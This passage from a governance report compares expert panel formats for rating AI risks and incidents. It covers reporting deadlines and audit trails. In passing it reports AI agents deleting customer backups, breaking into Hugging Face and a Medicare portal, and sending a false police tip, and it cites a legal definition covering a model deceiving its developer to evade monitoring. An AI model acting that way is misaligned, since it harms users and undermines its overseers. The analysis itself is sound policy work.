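Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together. On the four-hour puzzle, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. The two remaining members of group B gave the same final answer on each of the last three puzzles. But the groups' estimates did not move closer to each other on the hard puzzles, and on the four-hour one the gap between them grew from 18 points to 25.

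This is probably the clearest example from an AI panel of why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If SaferAI had run only group B, it would have seen near-perfect agreement that a model able to solve the hardest puzzle raises the chance of success to 38%. Group A alone would have given 72%, also with little disagreement, so at least one of these figures must be far from the truth.

People in group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. People in group B thought that real malware development is messier than the puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Both arguments are sensible, but the groups disagree about what the test measures, and more puzzles of the same kind would not settle that. Murray and colleagues suggest measuring uplift directly instead.

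It is less clear that the discussions caused the split. The two most sceptical experts could have ended up together by luck, since randomly dividing five people into groups of three and two would pair them one time in ten. The groups' first estimates on the second puzzle already differed by about 16 points, after only one short discussion.

However, the first estimates were independent only on the first puzzle. By the fifth, everyone had heard their group's views four times. One member of group B wrote, next to an estimate for the last puzzle, that the discussion had been a reason to think more about whether the challenge resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. Such a change in how a member reads the question would affect every later answer. A panel that rates a series of hazards in one sitting has the same problem. It could collect private ratings for all the hazards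 before discussing any.

The average of the five final answers on the hardest puzzle is 58%, at least 12 points away from what anyone in the room believed. A company would learn more from two figures, each with the argument for it. It could also add a step in which each group reads the other's reasons and then estimates again. This would show whether the members of group B had considered and rejected the argument about unskilled criminals or hadn't thought of it.

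The discussions did catch one large outlier. On the easiest puzzle, one member of group B first put the chance of success at 75%, while nobody else went above 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that person lowered this to 30%. The average of all seven people's estimates fell from 35% to 28%, almost entirely because of this change. But two other experts kept their misreading through the whole workshop. Removing their answers afterwards was reasonable, but a panel should decide in advance when it will do this, because it is tempting to assume that anyone with an odd answer misunderstood.

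The wording was ambiguous. Participants asked how strong the victim's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling them would reduce this. Everyone also saw the 25% baseline before answering, and Hemming and colleagues' guide to IDEA advises against showing such figures early. Group B's answers stayed fairly close to 25% throughout, which may reflect caution, anchoring or both.

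### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

SaferAI's next panel used a fuller version of IDEA. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated how AI would change attacks on small businesses using ransomware, software that criminals use to lock up a company's data and demand money. This time the experts gave ranges as well as best guesses.

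The organisers had split the risk into parts:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success was itself calculated by multiplying the chances of success at several steps, such as getting into the network and moving around inside it. For each part, the experts received an estimate for a world without useful AI and said how that estimate would change if criminals had a model that could solve a given test task. The organisers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, because AI could hardly improve them.

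The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and only their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder. Part of the reason is that probabilities can't exceed 100%. A step that succeeds 25% of the time can become at most four times as likely to succeed, while the number of attackers has no such limit. So the narrower spread on probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that the experts knew more about them.

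Multiplying the parts makes the disagreement larger, so an expert who is slightly more pessimistic about everything can end up with a total far higher than the others'. If one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each three times another's, the first expert's total is 27 times as high.

Something like this seems to have happened. The study simulated yearly damage many times, each time using the answers of one randomly chosen expert. The average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. Rare, very large losses do belong in an average, but someone who sees only the average could take it for a typical outcome. A panel that estimates losses in money should also report the median.

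The study also examined whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each person, it correlated the width of their ranges with the distance between their best guesses and the group's average. A correlation near 1 would mean that the person gave wider ranges the further their guesses were from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some people were about as confident when they were far from the group as when they were close to it.

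This can be a sign of overconfidence or of knowledge. On the backup panel, D would look bad on this measure because D was far from the others, even though D had good reason to be sure. The measure is more useful for showing the facilitator whom to question. Anyone who is far from the group and gives a narrow range either knows something the others don't or has made a mistake, and the facilitator can ask which.

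Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, although the question asked how much AI would add. Another gave identical answers for every test task linked to one part of the risk, as if the model's capability made no difference. This could reflect a considered opinion or fatigue. An online form could flag both patterns and ask people to confirm their answers, which is easier than finding the problems in the data later.

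Lorenz and Fritz report that the experts moved closer together, with a measure of the panel's spread falling by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The experts' written reasons did not mention the panel's average as an influence, so it is hard to know how much of the movement came from new arguments and how much from conformity. As in the first pilot, there is no outcome against which to check whether the second answers were better, and Lorenz and Fritz advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

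### A Delphi with 272 experts

The largest of the four panels was a real Delphi with no meeting. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran it online in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which experts spread 100 points over five severity levels. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

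Assuming things would carry on as they are, the average expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24.

These alarming numbers are based on a broad definition of "catastrophic", which covers over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert who expects a few very costly years of AI-assisted fraud and one who fears a pandemic can therefore assign points to the same category. According to the study, forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but used far stricter definitions, such as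 800 million deaths.

The figures also don't give the chance that at least one of the risks leads to catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same few events would cause them all, it could be little higher than the highest figure for any single risk, about 22%. The study warns against deriving a joint figure from its results, because it didn't ask the experts for one.

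MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, opens with the finding that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and argues that this would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks. The count depends on the 10% threshold, which the researchers describe in the full study as a reference level for comparing risks. They write that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it, and sampling error alone could do the same. For example, the average for false or misleading information, one of the five most severe risks, was 12.8%, with a plausible range from 8.9% to 18.1%.

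An average can also hide a split, as on the backup panel. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other 20 put it at 42%, the average is 10%. The experts in the study disagreed most about the extremes, so a decision-maker can learn more from the full distributions than from the count of 18.

### What the questionnaire did to the numbers

The design of the questionnaire probably affected the answers. People who divide points among boxes tend towards an equal split, which here would be 20 points per level. That could push up the figures for unlikely outcomes and may be one reason no risk fell below 5%. A company could test this by giving half its panel a form with four levels, in which "severe" and "catastrophic" share a box, and then asking them to divide that box's points between the two.

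The experts also rated only the risks they knew about. This keeps out guesses, but a different group rated each risk, from 34 people to 163. If specialists worry most about their own subject, each figure is somewhat too high, and if some specialists worry more than others, the ranking is distorted too. All the experts did, however, pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and the concentration of power came second, and both risks were also near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI came eighth on this question and only 20th for severity.

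Comparisons between the two scenarios are more reliable, because the same people answered both. Their average severity rating fell by 0.36 to 0.53 levels, depending on the risk, when they assumed practical efforts to reduce that risk. But anyone who sees the two scenarios side by side can tell which is supposed to be safer, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Risks with high starting ratings also had more room to fall.

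The ranking by average severity should carry little weight near the top, because three risks tied at 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44. The average is also a poor guide to the extremes. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both averaged 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. A panel choosing between two hazards with the same average should look at the points assigned to the highest severity level.

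Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, all the written comments without names, and an AI-generated summary of the comments, which they could check against the comments themselves. Later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in. This saved a lot of typing but made keeping an old answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged rating is weaker evidence of conviction than one the expert entered again from scratch.

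Dropout was low for such a long questionnaire, but it could still have shifted the averages. If the 58 people who left early had put the chance of catastrophe 5 percentage points lower than those who stayed, leaving them out would raise the average by about 1 point, for example from 9.5% to 10.5%.

Who took part may matter more. The researchers invited 826 people directly, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. SaferAI's ransomware panel had almost the same rate, with nine of 43. The MIT study also let people nominate themselves, and people who are worried about AI risks may be more willing to spend hours rating them. Its researchers acknowledge this possible bias, and cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than superforecasters do. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. A later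 panel could include both groups and report their answers separately.

The study also asked who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. Its consensus rule for these answers has a small inconsistency. The main text and the supplement both require at least 90% of the experts to be within one level of the median, but the main text also requires more than 60% to choose the median itself, while the supplement requires more than 50%. An item on which 55% of the experts chose the median could therefore pass under the supplement's rule but would fail under the main text's. For severity, the researchers set no consensus threshold and reported the distributions instead, which suits answers spread over several levels.

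One of the 24 risks did not fit the rating form. Experts had to rate the severity of mistreating AI systems, in case such systems can be harmed, but none of the ten types of harm in the criteria covered harm to an AI system. The researchers told them to adapt the human rights column. Many found this difficult, and their comments showed that they had understood the question in different ways. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the issue is unimportant. More rounds could not have fixed the problem, because the experts were answering different questions. Six people had tested the questionnaire beforehand by thinking aloud as they filled it in. They did catch another problem, which was that yearly losses from some risks had already passed the original financial threshold for a catastrophe, $10 billion.

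Unlike the two SaferAI panels, this one made estimates for a period with a fixed end date. In late 2030, anyone will be able to check whether a given risk has caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at least where investigators agree that AI was the cause. Even then, the results for 24 overlapping risks over a single five-year period will reveal only a little about how well calibrated the experts were. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, there would be only about a 15% chance that none of the 18 did, so that outcome would be strong evidence against the estimates. It would be much weaker evidence if the risks rise and fall together. The experts' estimates of how likely each risk was to cause minor, substantial and severe harm will be more informative, because far more of those outcomes will have happened by then.

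## How long does each format take, and can it meet reporting deadlines?

The experts in MIT's Delphi could spend months on their answers because they had no legal deadline. A company that discovers an incident may have 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days to tell the authorities, depending on what happened and where it operates. A Delphi at its usual pace is too slow for these deadlines, but a panel that meets once can keep to them if its members are on call.

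### The deadlines in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025) to developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Under the reporting rules, published on the legal site Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

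An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the limit as 15 days from the incident, but under the statute the 15 days start at discovery. Discovery can come long after the incident. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The tip was probably not a critical safety incident, but it shows that detection can take much longer than any panel meeting.

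New York will be stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The limit is again 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report could pay up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law, also with a 72-hour limit, takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

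The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The July 2025 version of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines. A company has 2 days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

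The shortest deadline has the weakest legal basis. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force's leaders also warned companies against "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the leaders is still designing the reporting system, so companies can't yet know how many hours "immediately" allows.

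| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
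| EU AI Act | In force | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Learning that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| White House demand | No stated penalty | Any incident involving the company's models | "Immediately" |

### Does a panel have to rate the incident first?

None of these rules requires a severity rating from 1 to 5. The state laws and the EU rules depend on whether an event belongs to a legal category. Sometimes the facts alone settle this. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Once a company knows that its model was out of control and that someone was hurt, it doesn't need a panel to rate the severity.

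Other parts of the definition require judgement. In New York, a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Experts could easily disagree about whether one act of deception has materially increased such a risk.

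A severity rating isn't enough to decide whether an incident is legally reportable either, because the rating levels don't match the legal thresholds. Level 3 on MIT FutureTech's scale covers 1 to 99 casualties, and New York's threshold of 50 falls within that range. A single death caused by loss of control is also level 3, but it is a critical safety incident on its own, so a company that reported only incidents rated level 4 or higher would miss it. The rating form should therefore include a separate question about whether the incident may be reportable, and someone with legal training should check the answer.

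New York's wording also makes it risky to wait for the panel. Suppose the deleted backups belonged to a hospital, and D knows that a patient died because doctors couldn't open a file. If the panel meets four days later and only then "determines" that a critical safety incident has occurred, the state could argue that the 72 hours began when D learned about the death.

So far, few incidents seem to have triggered the state reporting deadlines. California officials said that OpenAI agents' break-in at the software platform Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout has clearly met it. The original backup case, with a six-hour outage and no injuries, almost certainly wouldn't meet it either. That case might count as serious harm to property in the EU,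 and the White House demand seems to cover it because the demand has no stated severity threshold.

US federal guidance leaves the severity scale to companies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document from the government's standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), advises organisations to establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for incidents and near misses. It mentions the agent's uninstructed actions and their impact on internal or external systems as factors that affect severity, but it defines no severity levels and lists incident severity scores as an area for future work.

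The document advises companies to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, to automate enforcement where they can, and to build ways to block or shut down an agent quickly. A company that follows this advice can stop the agent within minutes and rate the incident afterwards.

### How long panels have taken

Published times range from half an hour to several months, partly because the panels had very different amounts to do:

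| Format or study | Time |
|---|---|
| IDEA in the study of 25 research claims | About 30 minutes per claim |
| Nominal group technique | 40 to 70 minutes per question at the fungal toxin meetings |
| SaferAI's malware pilot | A two-hour session, with 15 minutes for each of five puzzles |
| RAND's study of biological attack plans | A two-day meeting, after scoring in advance |
| IDEA by email in the reef study | Ten days for the discussion alone |
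| SaferAI's ransomware study | Weeks or months, with 50 estimates per expert in each round |
| A typical three-round Delphi | Three to four months |

Nominal groups can take longer than the fungal toxin meetings did. A group that uses the full time for silent writing, turn-taking, clarification and voting takes 90 minutes to answer one question.

The sessions seem quick partly because their times leave out preparation. Someone had to write the descriptions of SaferAI's puzzles, find the experts and explain the task before the 15 minutes could begin. For an AI incident, the panel needs a short account of what the agent did. Engineers may need a day or more to reconstruct this from the logs, so the rating may be the fastest part of the process.

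The long studies required a lot of work as well as waiting. Assuming eight-hour days, RAND's eight adjudicators spent a combined 128 hours in their meeting, plus time scoring the plans beforehand. At five minutes per estimate, the ransomware study's two rounds of 50 estimates would take each expert more than eight hours.

Most of a Delphi's calendar time is spent waiting for outside experts, who fit questionnaires around their other work. A company can ask its own staff to answer within two days, so an incident Delphi could take much less than three months. But with that deadline, busy panellists may give shorter reasons, and D might leave out the other deployments.

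### The cost for five panellists

A simple formula separates the work from the waiting:

staff hours = (panellists × hours each) + facilitator's hours

total cost = (staff hours × hourly cost) + (days until the rating × cost of each day's delay)

The figures below are assumptions for the backup panel, which has one question to answer. Each panellist spends half an hour reading about the incident. The open meeting then lasts 30 minutes and the nominal group an hour. For IDEA, panellists spend 30 minutes on their first estimates, 45 on a live discussion and 15 on their second estimates. Each of the three Delphi rounds takes panellists 20 minutes, and they have two working days to answer. The facilitator needs a working day after each round to write a summary or, after the last round, the final result.

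| Format | Hours per panellist | Facilitator's hours | Total staff hours | Calendar days until a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Nominal group | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 |
| IDEA, live | 2 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Delphi, three fast rounds | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 11 to 13 |

At $150 an hour, staff time costs between $900 and $2,250, depending on the format. The $1,350 difference is small for a company deciding whether to tell senior management about a dangerous fault.

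Delay can cost far more. Suppose the fault has a 1% chance each day of deleting another customer's backups, at a cost of $500,000. Each day's delay then costs $5,000 on average, or about $60,000 over a 12-day Delphi. If the company switches off the agent first, it avoids most of this cost and has only the legal deadline to meet.

With these assumptions, an open meeting or a nominal group can finish within 24 hours, and live IDEA within 72 hours. The fast Delphi can meet California's 15-day deadline only if it starts within about two days of discovery. New York's 72-hour limit includes weekends. If a company learns about a critical safety incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it must report by 6 p.m. on Monday, which leaves one working day. A company that wants a panel's view by then needs panelists who are available at the weekend.

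### A provisional rating within hours

A company can use different formats at different stages of an incident. It could get a quick provisional rating from two or three people on duty, hold a full panel a few days later, and use Delphi only for revising the rating scale.

California and New York laws both let a developer amend its report when it learns more, so a first report doesn't need a final rating. Waiting for certainty has already delayed one disclosure. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

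**Within about four hours,** two or three duty raters would each read the first account of the incident and privately write down a rating, the facts behind it, and whether anyone may be in imminent danger. If any rater reports such danger, the legal team would immediately check whether the 24-hour limit applies.

The number of duty raters matters because one person may not know the decisive fact. If the company had picked one of the five backup panellists at random, the chance of picking someone who didn't know about the other deployments would have been 60%. The chance that no rater knew would have been 30% with two raters and 10% with three.

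The rule for combining their ratings matters even more. With three raters drawn at random from the backup panel, the highest rating would reach the escalation threshold of 3 nine times out of ten, because the three need to include only D or E. The median would reach it only three times out of ten, because they would need to include both. The company should therefore use the highest rating at this stage. This will cause false alarms, but the fuller panel can correct them a few days later.

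**Within two or three days,** five panellists would hold a short estimate-talk-estimate session on any incident that a duty rater rated 3 or higher. They would share facts before sharing levels. Each session would take about 10 staff hours, the same as the nominal group in the table. A company that had 100 incidents a year and sent 30 to the panel would use 400 staff hours a year, assuming the three duty ratings take one hour in total per incident. Sending all 100 straight to the panel would take 1,000.

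This saves time, but the panel never sees an incident that all the duty raters rate 1 or 2. The company could send the panel a small random sample of these incidents to find out how often the duty raters miss something.

Panellists should give their first ratings before they hear the provisional one, or they may anchor on it. This will be difficult if the company has already told its managers or a regulator that the incident is "level 4". People may also hesitate to lower a rating that led to a report, because doing so would make the report look unnecessary, or to raise one, because doing so would make the company look careless. Reporting the provisional rating as a range, such as "2 to 4", would make it easier to change. GovAI also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

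Once a year or so, a larger group could use Delphi to revise the scale. The company could collect cases in which duty raters and the panel disagreed, and ask which wording caused the disagreements. The backup panel would contribute its two readings of "plausible". Taking three or four months is acceptable because raters can keep using the old scale in the meantime. Delphi's anonymity also helps, since a stricter definition may make an executive's department look worse.

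### What other fields already do

Other safety fields have long used provisional ratings. Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, then raised the rating to 5 within a week and to 7, the highest level, after a month. In hospital emergency departments, a nurse usually decides how urgent a patient's case is before a doctor makes a diagnosis. But nurses have standard categories and see many patients a day, while an AI duty rater may see a serious incident only a few times a year. Drills, which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend for incident response in general, would give duty raters some of this practice.

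Rating again after a discussion also has precedents in the RAND/UCLA method and RAND's biological study, though both dealt with planned lists of cases rather than emergencies. Medical researchers often use Delphi to agree on definitions and criteria, which is similar to revising a severity scale.

The three-stage design for AI incidents, the four-hour limit, the use of the highest duty rating and the yearly revision are all proposals, and none appears to have been tested in an AI company. Official advice may fill some of the gaps. The NIST bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the institute's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

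Until then, a company could test the design on its own past incidents. It could give duty raters only what was known in the first four hours, give a panel what was known after three days, and count how often the provisional rating would have led to a missed deadline or an unnecessary report.

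## What record does each format leave for an auditor?

A company can find out why a panel misjudged an incident only if someone kept a record. An auditor here is anyone outside the panel who checks how it reached its rating, whether from a hired firm, a regulator or another part of the company. A rating is auditable if the auditor can recompute it and can see what evidence the panel had, who rated, what each member first thought, and what changed and why.

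### Four files on the deleted backups

Suppose the fault deletes a second customer's backups a year later, and an auditor opens the backup panel's file. Its contents depend on the format:

| Question | Open discussion | Nominal group | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence did the panel have? | The incident report, if someone attached it | The report and the shared list of facts | The report, the summaries between rounds and the customer team's answer | The report and whatever members noted from their own research |
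| Who rated? | Five names | Five names, with unsigned ballots | Five codes | Five codes |
| What did each first think? | No record | No record in the standard version | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 3%, 5%, 8%, 35%, 60% |
| What changed? | No record | No record in the standard version | Each member's rating in three rounds | Each member's two estimates |
| Why? | Perhaps a line in the minutes | The facts, but not whose rating they changed | Written comments | Written reasons, plus any notes of the discussion |
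| Can an outsider recompute the result? | No, only "level 2, agreed" | Yes, a median of 3 | Yes, a median of 3 | Yes, an average of 25% |

The auditor can't tell from the open meeting's file whether the panel dismissed the other deployments or never heard about them. Dismissing them would be an error of judgement, but never hearing about them would be a problem with how the company runs its meetings, which needs a different remedy. A recording would help only a little, because D never mentioned the deployments. Some people may also say less if they know a lawyer could listen later.

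The backup panel's nominal group did collect first ratings, but if the ballots carry no codes to match each panelist's first and second ratings, the auditor sees only that 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 became 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The auditor can't tell whether everyone moved by at most one level or whether A jumped from 1 to 4 while D dropped from 4 to 2.

Delphi and IDEA leave the fullest records because panellists do most of the work in writing. A Delphi file should include the original comments and the facilitator's summaries, so that the auditor can check what the facilitator left out. IDEA's record is weakest for the live discussion. If nobody takes notes, the file may omit A's explanation that the agent deletes backups only when a disk is nearly full.

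Official descriptions of IDEA are unclear about whether members must give reasons. Soares and colleagues list recorded reasons as a feature of the protocol in one table and the lack of recorded reasons as a weakness in another. A company should therefore require members to fill in the reasons box for both estimates.

### Anonymity against accountability

Anonymity helps people speak freely and stops a group from rejecting an idea because of who proposed it. But it also means that nobody has to answer for an individual vote, as *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) points out. D might never have mentioned the deployments under their own name, but if A manages the team that built the agent, the company has good reason to want to know which rating was A's.

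The usual answer is to hide names from colleagues and managers but not from everyone. It could work like this:

1. Someone outside the panellists' chain of command, such as the outside auditor, gives each of them a random code and keeps the list of names and codes (the key) sealed.
2. Panellists declare their interests, such as having built the agent or having a bonus that depends on its release. The declarations stay with the key, since "built the agent" would identify a person.
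3. Everyone submits a first rating and reasons under their code, with a time stamp, before any discussion.
4. The keyholder opens the key only for reasons the company set out in advance, and logs each opening.

Medical panels already do part of this. In one study that Logullo and colleagues quote, an administrator knew the panellists' identities but hid them from the co-chairs and the other members.

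The key lets an auditor check whether one person with a stake in the result decided it. Without A, the backup panel's first ratings are 2, 2, 4 and 5, and their median is 3 instead of 2. If the company had used the median of all five first ratings, A's rating alone would have kept the incident from senior management. That would be a good reason to read A's explanation closely, though it wouldn't prove that A was biased.

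Members of a small panel may still recognise one another's comments, so the company should promise only that managers won't see who gave which rating. It should also warn panellists that an auditor or a court might see this.

A time stamp is also only as trustworthy as the people who can edit the company's system. A stronger method is to send the auditor a hash of the file of first ratings before the discussion. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can't read the ratings from the hash but can later use it to confirm that the file is the same. The file must also contain a long random string, because five ratings from 1 to 5 have only 5⁵, or 3,125, possible combinations, and without the string a computer could find the right one by trying them all.

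### Lawsuits, trade secrets and dangerous details

A good record can be used against the company that keeps it. After the second deletion, D's note would show that people in the company knew about the danger, and in a US lawsuit the customer's lawyers could usually demand relevant internal documents. Inviting a company lawyer to the meeting may protect some legal advice but generally doesn't protect the underlying facts. Destroying the notes once a lawsuit looks likely can also lead to penalties. A company should decide how long to keep its panel files before anything goes wrong.

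Some companies may respond by writing less down. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests protecting developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme, and suggests that auditors approved by regulators could help detect misreporting. The two ideas work best together, because legal protection without checks would also benefit companies that leave out the worst facts.

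A company can usually give an auditor the ratings without exposing trade secrets. To recompute a result, the auditor needs only the ratings and the rule for combining them, and neither normally reveals how a model works. The reasons and evidence are more sensitive. For example, D's note could help an attacker if it explains exactly how to trigger the fault. The company can move such details to a restricted annex and state in the main file what the annex contains. At least one auditor should be able to read the annex, or the company could use it to hide an embarrassing fact.

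### Reporting standards from medicine

Medical researchers have written several checklists for reporting how a panel reached its conclusions. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items that researchers should report, including the evidence given to panellists, the definition of consensus, who was anonymous to whom, any departures from the plan, and the handling of conflicts of interest.

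*Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care*, by Jünger, Payne and colleagues, provides another checklist for Delphi. It advises researchers to report each round separately, including the group's average answer and how it changed. It also advises that an independent researcher coordinate the study if a member of the research team has a conflict of interest. By that standard, nobody from the team that built the agent should run the backup panel.

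Neither checklist requires individual ratings. Gattrell and colleagues ask studies to report the final outcome as themes or summary statistics, such as medians and ranges, so a study could follow their advice and still fail the audit test. This is understandable for a public journal article, but an auditor's confidential file can contain more. ACCORD also covers only health research, so an AI company would have to adapt it.

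Gattrell and colleagues' own project is a good example of how to record a decision to overrule a panel. To enter the checklist, an item needed at least 80% support in two or more rounds. An item on describing the role of patients and the public got 87.5%, then 73.1%, then 76.0%, so it failed. The 11-member steering committee unanimously restored it, and the paper reports the votes and the committee's reasons. If senior managers overrule an AI panel, the file should likewise contain the panel's rating, the managers' rating and the reasons for the change.

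People don't always follow reporting standards. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that no reporting guideline for Delphi is widely adopted yet. Soares and colleagues write that every protocol they examined calls for transparent reporting, but that researchers do it poorly. They cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses new medicines for the health service in England. Of these, 23 used expert judgement, but only four of the assessments included specific details of the method, such as questionnaires or transcripts. Most of these companies left out the details even though they wanted a favourable decision from NICE, so AI companies probably won't do better voluntarily.

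### What AI panels have published

SaferAI's malware pilot reported more than the medical checklists require. Murray and colleagues published each expert's first and second estimates under a code number, so an outsider can recompute the averages and see which experts changed their estimates.

The reasons behind the estimates are harder to find. For the first four puzzles, 9 of the 24 pairs of estimates have no written reason, and 8 of those come from the more sceptical group B. The expert who went from 75% to 30% on the easiest puzzle gave no reason. The paper summarises each group's main argument, but a reader can't trace most of group B's numbers to an individual's reasoning.

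The appendix covers seven of the nine people who attended. Murray and colleagues removed some answers because the participants had misread the question, and the missing two appear to be those participants. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the removal changed the results. One of the paper's five authors is also listed as a participant. That may be harmless in a small pilot, but an auditor would want to know whether the author's estimates counted toward the results.

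*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes with a public dataset, and many of its 272 experts appear by name and employer as co-authors. Naming them fits the advice in *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* to identify experts who agree to it. An auditor should first check whether the dataset links each person's answers across the three rounds. Without that link, the auditor could recompute the averages but not see who changed their mind.

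The study's declaration of interests is less informative. The core researchers declare none, but the declaration says only that some of the experts may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. According to the study, anonymous, aggregated answers limit the influence of such interests. Anonymity may reduce the pressure on experts to please an employer, but biased answers still affect the average. If 20 out of 100 experts each raise their estimate by 10 points, the average rises by 2 points.

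### Who would do the auditing?

According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may not know what to check when they start work.

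Other outsiders already have access inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had agreed on a scope of work with each of four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

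These terms are too general to settle whether an evaluator can read a panel's deliberations. Employee-level access may not be enough, since most employees shouldn't be able to see their colleagues' private ratings, let alone the key. An "agreed scope" could include the panel's files or leave them out. A contract could settle this by giving the auditor the first ratings, the reasons and the right to ask for the key. The auditor should also choose which files to read, because the company could otherwise select only its best ones.

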